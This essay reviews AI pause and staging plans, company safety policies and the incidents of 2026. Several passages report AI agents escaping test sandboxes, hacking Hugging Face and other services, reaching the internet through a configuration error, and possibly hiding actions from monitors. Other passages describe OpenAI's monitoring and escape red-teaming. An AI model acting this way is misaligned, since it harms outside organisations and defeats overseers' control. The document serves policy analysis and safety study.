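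Hidden chips are another reason not to wait. If each side secretly kept the 1.5% of chips that inspectors failed to find, it could use them to work towards superintelligence. AI 2040 calculates that this would take more than a decade, because a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. It puts the chance that such a project reaches expert-level AI undetected before 2040 at around 10%.

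Better algorithms make cheating easier every year. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI's team assumed, a training run that took 100,000 chips at the start of the deal would take only two after ten years. Plan A would slow algorithmic progress by discouraging work on it, but Alexander thinks stopping it entirely could require authoritarian measures. He adds that nuclear war and engineered pandemics remain a threat while people wait. He expects alignment research to take decades, not centuries, to bring the risk from AI below these other risks.

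### Plan S and other ways to slow down

These reasons for speed apply to any long halt, but how strong they are depends on the state of the world when the halt ends. Supporters of Plan S want a halt of more than 25 years. In the authors' version, people keep using existing AI systems and build data centres to run them, but nobody trains new ones. Kokotajlo thinks even this would change society over the following 20 years as much as the internet did. The authors prefer Plan A because they expect a shutdown to collapse eventually, though one of them conceded in the discussion that Plan S might be better.

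A critic in the same discussion, under the AI Futures Project's announcement, saw a weakness in this version of Plan S. If chips keep improving and factories keep expanding during the shutdown, the race will resume at a faster pace than before. The critic would reduce the number of chips and ban research into better ones.

Another participant would go further and dismantle the supply chain. Governments would destroy the most advanced chip factories and the machines that make their chips, and split up the teams that know how to build them. If the deal then collapsed, it might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading AI systems again, which would give diplomats time to revive the deal. China's experience gives that estimate some support. One reader noted that China had been trying since about 2019 to build the most advanced type of chip-making machine, and by 2025 had a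 prototype that hadn't yet made a working chip.

One Plan A author replied that dismantling the supply chain might be at least as good as Plan A, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be a much greater threat in a world with hardly any compute than in one full of data centres. The participant answered that spies would probably find such a project and that its chips might break after about five years. The financial cost would be enormous, but investors would probably panic at the announcement of Plan A too, because they couldn't know when progress would resume.

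Under a variant called Plan A*, governments would restrict the supply of chips but let research on algorithms continue, the reverse of the original plan. Limits on chips are easier to enforce than limits on research. The participant who suggested the variant thought that restricting chips alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

A critic illustrated this with an imaginary case in which an Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the method also makes the system smarter. The American regulator has 200 employees and is busy with complaints about bias and about an ocean data centre that harms fish. European and American companies have copied the method by the time the regulator contacts India, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a slightly better product. The critic doubted that regulation of this kind could slow algorithmic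 progress by more than a factor of two.

The choice between Plan A and Plan A* depends on what would happen in a crisis. If the deal fails, Plan A leaves governments with a lot of new compute that they have to destroy quickly. Plan A* leaves much less to destroy, but the better algorithms can't be withdrawn. Planners have good reason to prefer restricting chips from the start if they doubt that a president would order the destruction of hundreds of data centres, some of them American.

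Supporters of a longer halt also need to say what people would do with the extra time. One supporter, like MIRI, wants to use it to make people smarter, and compares building superintelligence now to making an irreversible decision while drunk. Kokotajlo's side replied that a small group of enhanced people might simply build superintelligence faster. Raising the intelligence of the whole population would take at least 30 or 40 years, and probably longer, because most parents would hesitate until the first enhanced children had grown up.

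### Open research and dangerous algorithms

The most serious technical objection to Plan A is that if researchers publish everything, somebody may publish an algorithm so efficient that it produces superintelligence on modest hardware. Inspections of large data centres would then be nearly useless. The reader who raised this in the AI Futures Project's discussion would treat AI research more like research on nuclear weapons or military radar. Only researchers with security clearance would have access to it, and Chinese and American officials would be constantly present in each other's laboratories.

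Another participant pointed out that both governments would still learn of any breakthrough and could exploit it in secret. The reader replied that this would be very bad but better than giving the algorithm to everyone. AI 2040 also raises the concern that restricting researchers' speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether a system is safe.

AI 2040 predicts that openness itself will slow algorithmic progress, because companies will spend less on ideas that their rivals can copy at once. Critics replied that being first still brings an advantage, and that researchers like to publish. One participant said that Romeo Dean, an author of the plan, accepted in a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation.

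That concession makes the imaginary Indian case more important, since regulators would have to recognise a dangerous idea before it spread. Openness also makes it harder to keep progress reversible, because governments can destroy new data centres when a deal ends but can't recall ten years of published research. They could limit the damage by publishing each company's training goals and safety tests immediately, but holding back new algorithms until inspectors have had time to review them. This would keep much of the protection against secret loyalties, though the two governments could still misuse what they saw.

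### What inspectors can't verify

Inspectors can count chips, but they can't see what leaders intend or what a researcher works out on paper. One reader argued that countries rarely abandon an agreement openly, and instead interfere with it quietly while stopping short of anything that would provoke retaliation. The reader cited the plan's admission that a cheating country could hide research inside the data that inspectors monitor. AI 2040 gives a target confidence level for the location of compute, but the reader found no comparable figure for this kind of cheating.

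The authors answer that a secret project would have too little compute to advance quickly and would probably be found. They also expect AI to help develop reliable lie detectors. One of them gave this about a two-thirds chance of happening during a stop at expert level, but said the plan doesn't depend on it. However, another reply from the authors' side gives lie detectors as one reason to be very confident by 2040 that no secret project exists. Without lie detectors, each government would have to rely more on spies and on the difficulty of hiding a large project.

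China may never sign a deal. Alexander thinks one would suit China because it is behind, and an enforced tie would improve its position. Some of the critics Zvi discusses reply that China wouldn't accept an agreement that preserved an American lead, while the United States would insist on one. Another reader objected that "AI 2040" treats China as a single person, when a deal that made ordinary citizens rich might weaken the leaders who had to approve it. The answer was that those leaders would be in far more danger if they lost the race.

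Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese developers learn a lot from American progress, so slowing American development would also slow China's. This plan is close to Aguirre's proposal, and it would let the American government begin before it has proof of China's good faith.

### Do the interests of the AI systems count?

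Plan A would keep an enormous number of expert-level systems working inside guarded data centres for years. Nobody knows whether these systems would have experiences that can go well or badly for them, but if they do, the stop affects them as well as humans. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan should at least discuss this possibility, including whether developers could choose designs that aren't conscious.

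If Kokotajlo's billion systems thought 100 times as fast as people, and their experience kept pace with their thinking, they would live through 100 billion years of experience in each calendar year, about 12 times as much as all of humanity. Even with a 1% chance that such systems have experiences at all, the expected amount would be about an eighth of humanity's. People might lose little if the stop were extended to 2100, since they would already have the new medicine and the dividend. The extension could greatly harm the systems if their lives were bad, or benefit them if they enjoyed their work.

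The plan offers rewards to misaligned systems that cooperate. Readers asked why aligned systems should get nothing, and an author replied that they should be rewarded too, although nobody has worked out how. Zvi thinks it would be a serious mistake to treat misaligned systems better than aligned ones. He also criticises the plan for focusing on control and saying too little about how people's treatment of AI might affect its willingness to cooperate.

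One reader also warned that if developers treat an AI's wish for freedom as a sign of misalignment, training may teach AI systems to hide such wishes. Researchers would then lose evidence about both welfare and safety. This suggests that developers should let systems report what they want without penalising them. But a right to leave the data centre would defeat the containment this stage depends on, so that part of the conflict can't be resolved until people trust the systems more.

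### The authors' own odds

AI 2040 puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. That range may not be stable, since Kokotajlo had already changed his own estimate by the time he discussed the plan with Lawfare. He told 80,000 Hours that even if governments adopt the plan, there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

That 15% is hard to reconcile with the 50% chance that the deal fails or badly weakens by 2040. Kokotajlo thinks humans would more likely than not lose control in a race under present conditions. If every failure of the deal restarted such a race, the risk from this alone would be at least 25%. The 15% could still be right if many failures were mild, or if alignment research done before the collapse made a later race much safer. It may also apply only if governments carry out Plan A as written.

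Kokotajlo thinks people could probably solve alignment if they had enough time and carried out Plan A really well. Overall, though, he expects that "we are not going to solve these problems in time". He doesn't expect events to follow the plan even if humanity succeeds. He compares it to a war plan, which generals would be foolish to fight without, even though wars never go as they intended.

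## AI companies: safeguards tied to each level of capability

Plan A needs a verified deal between the United States and China. Until governments reach one, the companies that build the most capable AI largely set their own conditions for going further. They keep developing until a test shows that a model has a dangerous capability, and they promise to have stronger safeguards in place before the next step, which may be more training, wider use inside the company or a public release. ControlAI and MIRI would instead begin with a halt.

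Under this form of staging, companies give up little while models are weak, and the public benefits from each model along the way. Its weakness is that each company judges its own test results, under pressure from investors and rivals, and can rewrite the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both published such rules in 2023, and in 2026 both had to decide how much they would give up to keep them.

### Anthropic's policy and the plan behind it

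Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorts models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each higher level requires stronger protection against theft and misuse. The company committed to pause deployment, further scaling or both if tests showed a risk that it couldn't demonstrably control. It wanted the tests to reveal approaching dangers early, so that it would not train a dangerous model under weak security.

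Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, described a longer plan in *The Checklist* in 2024. He was giving his own view and expected most colleagues to disagree with some of it. The first period, preparation, covered the models of that time. In the second, AI systems could replace a person in any remote job, and they do much of the remaining safety research. In the third, AI is broadly superhuman, and Bowman thinks the largest decisions should go to institutions with the wisdom and democratic legitimacy to make them. He lists no tasks for Anthropic in this period because he hopes it will have none.

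He would accept imperfect alignment during the preparation, because people wouldn't yet trust AI with the highest-stakes decisions, and monitoring and other outside safeguards should prevent serious harm even from a system trying to cause it. Before superhuman systems arrive, however, the company must have "fully, perfectly" solved the core problems of alignment, or something almost as hard, such as making sure people can always correct the system. He expects human-level automated researchers to do most of that work.

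Readers objected that the most difficult step was the least developed. Zvi compared the plan to a business plan that describes the start and the eventual profit, but not what happens in between. One commenter saw no concrete research programme likely to produce a perfect solution, and would stop AI development at the level of top human scientists for perhaps five years or more, with the US government preventing anyone from building smarter systems. AI 2040 later proposed something similar. Another commenter doubted that the government could enforce such a stop within the next five years.

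Bowman also suggested a test for any company's safety policy, which he named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for his scepticism about these dangers. A policy passes if it would keep a rival company safe, or at least make its failure obvious, even if the rival put someone in charge who thought worries about AGI were mostly nonsense. Bowman found it hard to see how Anthropic's policy could pass unless respected outside organisations judged the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in particular circumstances.

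### Anthropic drops the pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the commitment to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It would instead publish safety roadmaps and reports on its models' risks.

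The reason is that if a careful company stops while a careless one a few weeks behind continues, the careless one soon has the most capable model. Bowman had already called staying near the frontier "perhaps our top priority" for the preparation period, subject to demanding safety rules, because a company without the newest models can't study them or show others that they can be made safe. He also warned that a long pause might threaten the company's survival.

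But a pause that depends on having a lead is least likely in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners. Bostrom puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months. If safeguards took six months to build and the nearest rival was three months behind, the leader could pause for at most half the time it needed without losing its lead. In 2024, a reader of *The Checklist* pointed out that Anthropic could amend its policy with almost no consequences, and thought it mattered most that the company be very clear whenever it loosened the rules. Anthropic did make the change in version 3.0 public, but whether it pauses now depends partly on its rivals' progress.

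### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI first published its equivalent in December 2023. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It concerns only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A model reaches the High level if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development too. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human guidance, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from only a general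 goal.

The Critical level for self-improvement, at which OpenAI would have to stop, is very high. One way to reach it is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. On that evidence, a company could speed up its research a great deal without reaching that level.

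When a model does become Critical, OpenAI must halt further development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would be adequate. Taken literally, the halt could end as soon as the company had written down its requirements. Elsewhere the framework is stricter, requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. An internal advisory group judges whether they do, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. A sceptical manager of the kind Bowman imagined could interpret "sufficiently" loosely. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, concluded that it wasn't much of a commitment and that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

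The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

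### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI first applied the rule in August 2026. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter security and a pause on any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown.

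Under a rule agreed in advance, OpenAI interrupted work on a valuable model before the model had hurt anyone, acting on a suspicion without waiting for proof. But it stopped only part of the work. Some Astra training already met the new standard and continued, while many other tasks waited for engineers to move them to safer systems.

OpenAI was late in revising the framework. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August, 11 days after the Astra announcement, it still described a broader revision as future work. There was also a dispute about who was applying the rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains.

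By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to call Astra its first Critical model. During tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the host computer. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI nevertheless judged the safeguards sufficient for release, with the most advanced cybersecurity abilities limited to a small group of testers. The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026), four weeks after it first suspected that the model had reached the Critical level.

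The evidence for those safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. In one test, the model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI relies on other layers, such as automatic classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts, to catch requests the model fails to refuse. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself and decided what counted as a good enough result.

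### What caused the pauses of 2026?

The Astra finding was only one of several reasons for stopping work that year.

| Company and time | What it stopped | Immediate cause | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Task by task, under new controls |
| OpenAI, summer | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Mainly the same attack | Smaller runs resumed first, and a large one on 28 August |
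| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra work below the new security standard | The Critical rule | Task by task |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Probably break-ins by its models | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A model's unauthorised internet access | Resumed on 1 October |
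| OpenAI, autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of internal tests | Still held back on 18 November |

In the July attack, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment during a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. In another statement, OpenAI presented the pause as an application of its general promise to slow or stop if going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk. OpenAI had made that promise before the attack but set no measurable threshold,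 so in practice the incident determined when the company acted on it.

The Critical rule could not have prevented the attack, because Astra wasn't involved and OpenAI had rated no other model Critical. OpenAI had recognised, in the framework's section on High cybersecurity capabilities, that a model able to get around sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's defences against every other risk. But its monitoring had concentrated on frontier training runs and models in internal use, and didn't cover every run in which a model used tools. The thresholds measured what a model could do if someone misused it or it misbehaved, and OpenAI had overestimated how well it could contain models below the Critical threshold.

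After the attack, OpenAI added a more useful kind of rule. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Stopping is therefore the default, and nobody has to argue for it while the danger continues. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

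Anthropic's pause fits the same pattern. On 30 July, the company disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. A month later, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had already dropped its broad pledge to pause, so this suggests that a company can stop without a formal commitment if the embarrassment or danger is great enough.

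### The September pause and the model that stayed behind

OpenAI's improved safeguards failed again within weeks. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, reach the internet and contact agents they should have been isolated from. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

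This pause also began with an incident, but the company did more to establish that it was safe to continue. It learned things from the agents that it could hardly have learned from weaker models, which somewhat supports Bostrom's view that a pause is most useful once the system exists. However, OpenAI reported no route to the internet that agents could "trivially" exploit while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could have found a difficult one.

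Outsiders had little chance to check before training resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after the event. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had described weaknesses in OpenAI's systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

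OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to how the companies say staging should work. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), said the company did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for staying within scope. A good result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, and a company that tested only major new models might have missed the change. It is unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra missed a pass mark set beforehand or whether managers judged the results too poor after seeing them.

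All the completed pauses lasted days or weeks, which was long enough to repair computer systems and review training but far too short for the years of alignment research that MIRI and AI 2040 describe. They show that a leading company will accept "great cost and delays", as OpenAI put it, after a visible failure, but not whether one would stop for a year while a rival caught up.

### Safety cases before further training

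On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration because engineers can't yet predict how AI will behave at each new level of capability as well as they can predict how an aircraft will behave.

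This would move the burden of proof to the developer. Under the Critical rule, work continues until tests reveal a danger, whereas a safety case would stop work unless the developer can give good reasons to continue. Miotti wants something similar in A Narrow Path, but with a government regulator judging the evidence. OpenAI's proposal covers training as well as release, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test.

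By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review between stages. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sandboxes, use by employees, and release to the public. During research, when alignment is least certain, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it now believes that frontier training should have no live internet access. As a model gains more access, the company relies more on the model's alignment. This order is sensible, but it makes the later reviews harder, because engineers can test a sandbox for holes much more easily than they can show that a model will behave well in millions of situations.

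OpenAI's advisory group and board committee may examine these decisions, but the decisions stay inside the organisation. A safety case written by the people who want to train the model and approved by their colleagues is better than none, but its value depends on whether someone with no stake in the outcome can read the evidence and disagree.

### *We Must Pace the Frontier*

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-step plan in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI companies admit independent evaluators who work inside them. Then the companies coordinate the pace of progress across the industry. Finally, governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

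The steps are ordered by how many others have to agree. A company can let in outside evaluators immediately, but it needs its rivals to coordinate a slowdown and foreign governments to make one global. Letting in evaluators also prepares for the later steps. No company will hold back for long on a competitor's word alone, but evaluators working inside both companies could check whether the competitor was holding back too. METR's stay at Anthropic showed how much such access can reveal and how much a company can still keep from the public.

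This reverses the order in Plan A, where an early deal between governments makes it safe for companies to slow down. Amodei's version can start sooner, but its later steps have the same problem that led Anthropic to weaken its own pledge. A company that expects its rivals to press ahead has a reason to go no further than the least burdensome step.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, the news agency ANI reported. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also backed Amodei. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, though, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. His objection has some merit, since companies did hold models back individually that year. But they chose when to do so, and a company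 that sees no problem in its own model won't delay it because others are worried.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four groups on 16 November. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed with President Trump in September.

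Altman had promised access like that of employees, but the programme falls well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

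The rules on publication are better. Apollo's six-person team will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi praised OpenAI's choice of groups and its decision to invite them voluntarily, but thought the company appeared to be retreating from Altman's promise.

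For now, the evaluators investigate and report, and OpenAI decides what to do next. Pressure from the courts may change that. In the same week, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court could use legal powers that the evaluators lack to examine the company's decisions, though probably long after the training runs in question had finished.

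## Objections to planning in stages

Critics raise five objections that apply to any staged plan, whichever goal it puts first. One is that the first stage might never end. The pauses that AI companies completed in 2026 lasted only days or weeks, but governments that halted AI for decades would face this risk. Critics also argue that emergency powers may outlast the emergency, that nobody may believe promises about later stages, that the goals may be impossible to separate, and that long plans work badly when planners know so little about the future.

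### A stage may never end

A decade without a disaster is weak evidence that a safety stage has met its goal, just as it is weak evidence that the world has reached what Ord calls existential security. It is also weak evidence that the danger was never real, in which case governments should end the stage at once.

The people in charge of a halt also have reasons to prolong it. The public would blame an official who ended it just before a catastrophe, but hardly anyone would blame one who kept it going, because patients don't know which medicines the halt delayed. Inspectors want to keep their jobs, and a government whose companies are behind may be glad to hold everyone else back.

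*Permanent Emergency*, an article on constitutional design, argues that constitutions devote far more attention to how an emergency begins than to how it ends. It criticises this neglect of the return to normal without concluding that emergency powers are incompatible with democracy. ControlAI's plan has the same imbalance. It sets exact compute thresholds above which developers need a licence, but its 20-year figure doesn't settle when the ban ends.

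*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, by the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), describes several ways to limit how long emergencies last. In the Roman Republic, an emergency expired automatically after six months. In 2017, about 36% of the constitutions surveyed set a time limit that only the legislature could extend, up from just under 19% in 1979. Bjørnskov and Voigt also think it reasonable that whoever exercises emergency powers should not decide when those powers end. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman would require a larger parliamentary majority for each successive extension.

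Suppose a council of 100 members governs an AI halt under Ackerman's rule and needs 51 votes for the first extension, 60 for the second, 70 for the third and 80 for the fourth. At the fourth vote, any 21 members can end the halt by refusing to extend it. Robin Hanson feared that a small group could prevent Ord's long reflection from ever ending. Ackerman's rule stops a small group from prolonging the halt, but it lets one end the halt while the danger remains. The 21 members might represent the countries with the most to gain from building superintelligence.

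A simple expiry date carries a similar risk. A 20-year ban that governments had to renew every year would need 19 renewals. If each had a 95% chance of passing, the ban would have a 38% chance of lasting the full 20 years. If governments had to renew it every five years instead, it would need three renewals and have an 86% chance.

The best reply to the objection is to use different defaults for different parts of a stage. The limit on dangerous training could stay in force until a published test was met, while the most intrusive powers, such as surprise searches and compulsory interviews, expired every year or two unless legislators renewed them. Legislators would often renew these powers, since the limit is hard to enforce without them, but they would have to defend each one separately. An independent body could also report each year on what evidence was still missing. These measures would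 make it harder to continue a stage out of habit, but they wouldn't solve the problem of judging safety.

### Emergency powers may outlast the emergency

Bjørnskov and Voigt count at least 137 countries that declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014, and at least 125 that did so during the COVID-19 pandemic. A state of emergency usually suspends some individual rights and shifts power from parliament and the courts to the executive. By 2017, about a quarter of constitutions with emergency provisions allowed governments to declare one in response to a "general danger", a phrase that could cover AI without any new law.

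*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, raised the figure to 75%. If a democracy normally had a 4% chance of beginning to erode each year, a 75% increase would raise that to 7%. The chance of erosion beginning within ten years would rise from about 34% to 52%.

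The two estimates cover the same countries and years, so the size of the effect evidently depends on the method. The cause is also uncertain. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts may declare an emergency to do so, and the same declaration by a different leader might do little harm.

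Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions and found that governments generally became much more repressive after declaring a state of emergency. Countries already under one were also more likely to suffer further terrorist attacks, so the emergency powers may not have achieved their purpose.

Legal limits offer only partial protection. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classified 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about 13%, as unlawful, and found that autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their constitutions. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that this pattern reversed during the pandemic, when unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies and the risk was higher in countries with a better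 rule of law. An AI plan therefore can't assume that established democracies will stay within the law when they feel threatened.

*Pandemic Backsliding*, a policy brief from V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, describes how Hungary's parliament voted in March 2020 to let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date. Parliament ended this in June, but the government declared new emergencies later that year and in 2022, when it cited the war in Ukraine. An emergency can also bring permanent changes. In 2018–2019, India effectively ended the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir by combining emergency measures with a constitutional change, according to the Israel Democracy Institute.

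Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, apply this worry to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Governments built the system for controlling nuclear weapons once, around a material that is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no equivalent material, so governments would have to keep tightening controls as the techniques spread, and would face the same demands again with the next powerful technology. They ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop. MIRI's draft treaty does state its limits, but those limits would have to keep falling as algorithms improve.

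Governments do sometimes give up such powers. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software, criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software, and proposed that the government should always be able to read private messages. Court rulings and executive action later removed the restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor also give an opposite example, in which terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped to expand FBI surveillance and the public accepted it.

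They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. ControlAI's plan clearly acts on undemonstrated harms, but it would work through parliaments and treaties rather than bypass normal lawmaking. Whether it restricts people who aren't directly responsible depends on the danger. A developer is directly responsible if its model escapes, but not if a terrorist misuses the model.

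The figures on emergencies probably overstate the danger from inspecting data centres, which doesn't require a government to suspend elections or censor the press. They are more relevant to a ban on research, enforced through interviews with scientists and intelligence gathering. Supporters of staged plans can answer much of this objection by relying on ordinary legislation, keeping the courts open and writing down what inspectors may never do. Their answer is weaker if AI advances so quickly that only a president can act in time.

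### Promises about later stages may not be believed

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why a government may abandon a good plan even if nothing unexpected happens. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood protection there. But people foresee that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build, and the government pays for dams. Its plan was time-inconsistent, meaning that the best choice in advance was no longer the best when the time came.

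A staged plan can fail in the same way. Suppose the leading AI powers ask other countries to accept limits now in return for a fifth of the benefits of superintelligence later. If the benefits are worth 100, the leaders must give up 20 to keep their promise. During the first stage, the other countries can inflict a loss of 50 on leaders that cheat, for example by withholding chips. Once the leaders have superintelligence, the others can perhaps inflict a loss of only 5, so the leaders would gain 15 by breaking their promise. The other countries can foresee this, so they refuse to sign, even though the deal would have made everyone better off.

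The leaders may be sincere when they make the promise. Anthropic presumably meant its pledge to pause, but dropped it when the company might have lost its position by keeping it. Citizens face the same problem, since a government that no longer needs their labour may find it easy to cancel a dividend.

One partial answer is to make the deal early. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) points out that nobody yet knows who will develop superintelligence, or where. Most people gain less from extra wealth the richer they are, so they would benefit from a kind of insurance in which the eventual winner shares some of its gains. This gives countries a reason to sign before they know who will win, but the winner would still need some other reason to share its gains afterwards.

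Bostrom and colleagues also argue that how much the winners share matters less than whether they share anything. If the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of it could give everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year. An extremely rich state might greatly improve life for the rest of the world with 0.1% of its income. In the example above, a promise to share slightly less than 5% is believable, unlike a promise to share 20%, because whoever made it would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. If superintelligence makes the world rich enough, the smaller promise may be sufficient.

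Money wouldn't replace lost political power, however. Countries could better protect their political power by keeping some leverage through the later stages. For example, countries hosting the easily destroyed data centres in AI 2040 could bargain for some control over them. The leaders could also pay in advance, perhaps by giving other countries shares in AI companies during the first stage.

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules that are hard to change. This advice conflicts with the remedies for the first two objections, which rely on powers that expire and decisions that later legislators can revise. A treaty could make benefit-sharing hard to change and inspectors' powers easy to end, but a future government that wanted to escape its obligations might attack both provisions.

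### The goals may not be separable

A safety regime will last only if ordinary people accept it for decades, and they are more likely to do so if it brings them visible benefits. Countries would have little reason to join a coalition that spent everything on defence. If this is right, stability partly depends on flourishing, so a plan can't postpone flourishing until stability is secure.

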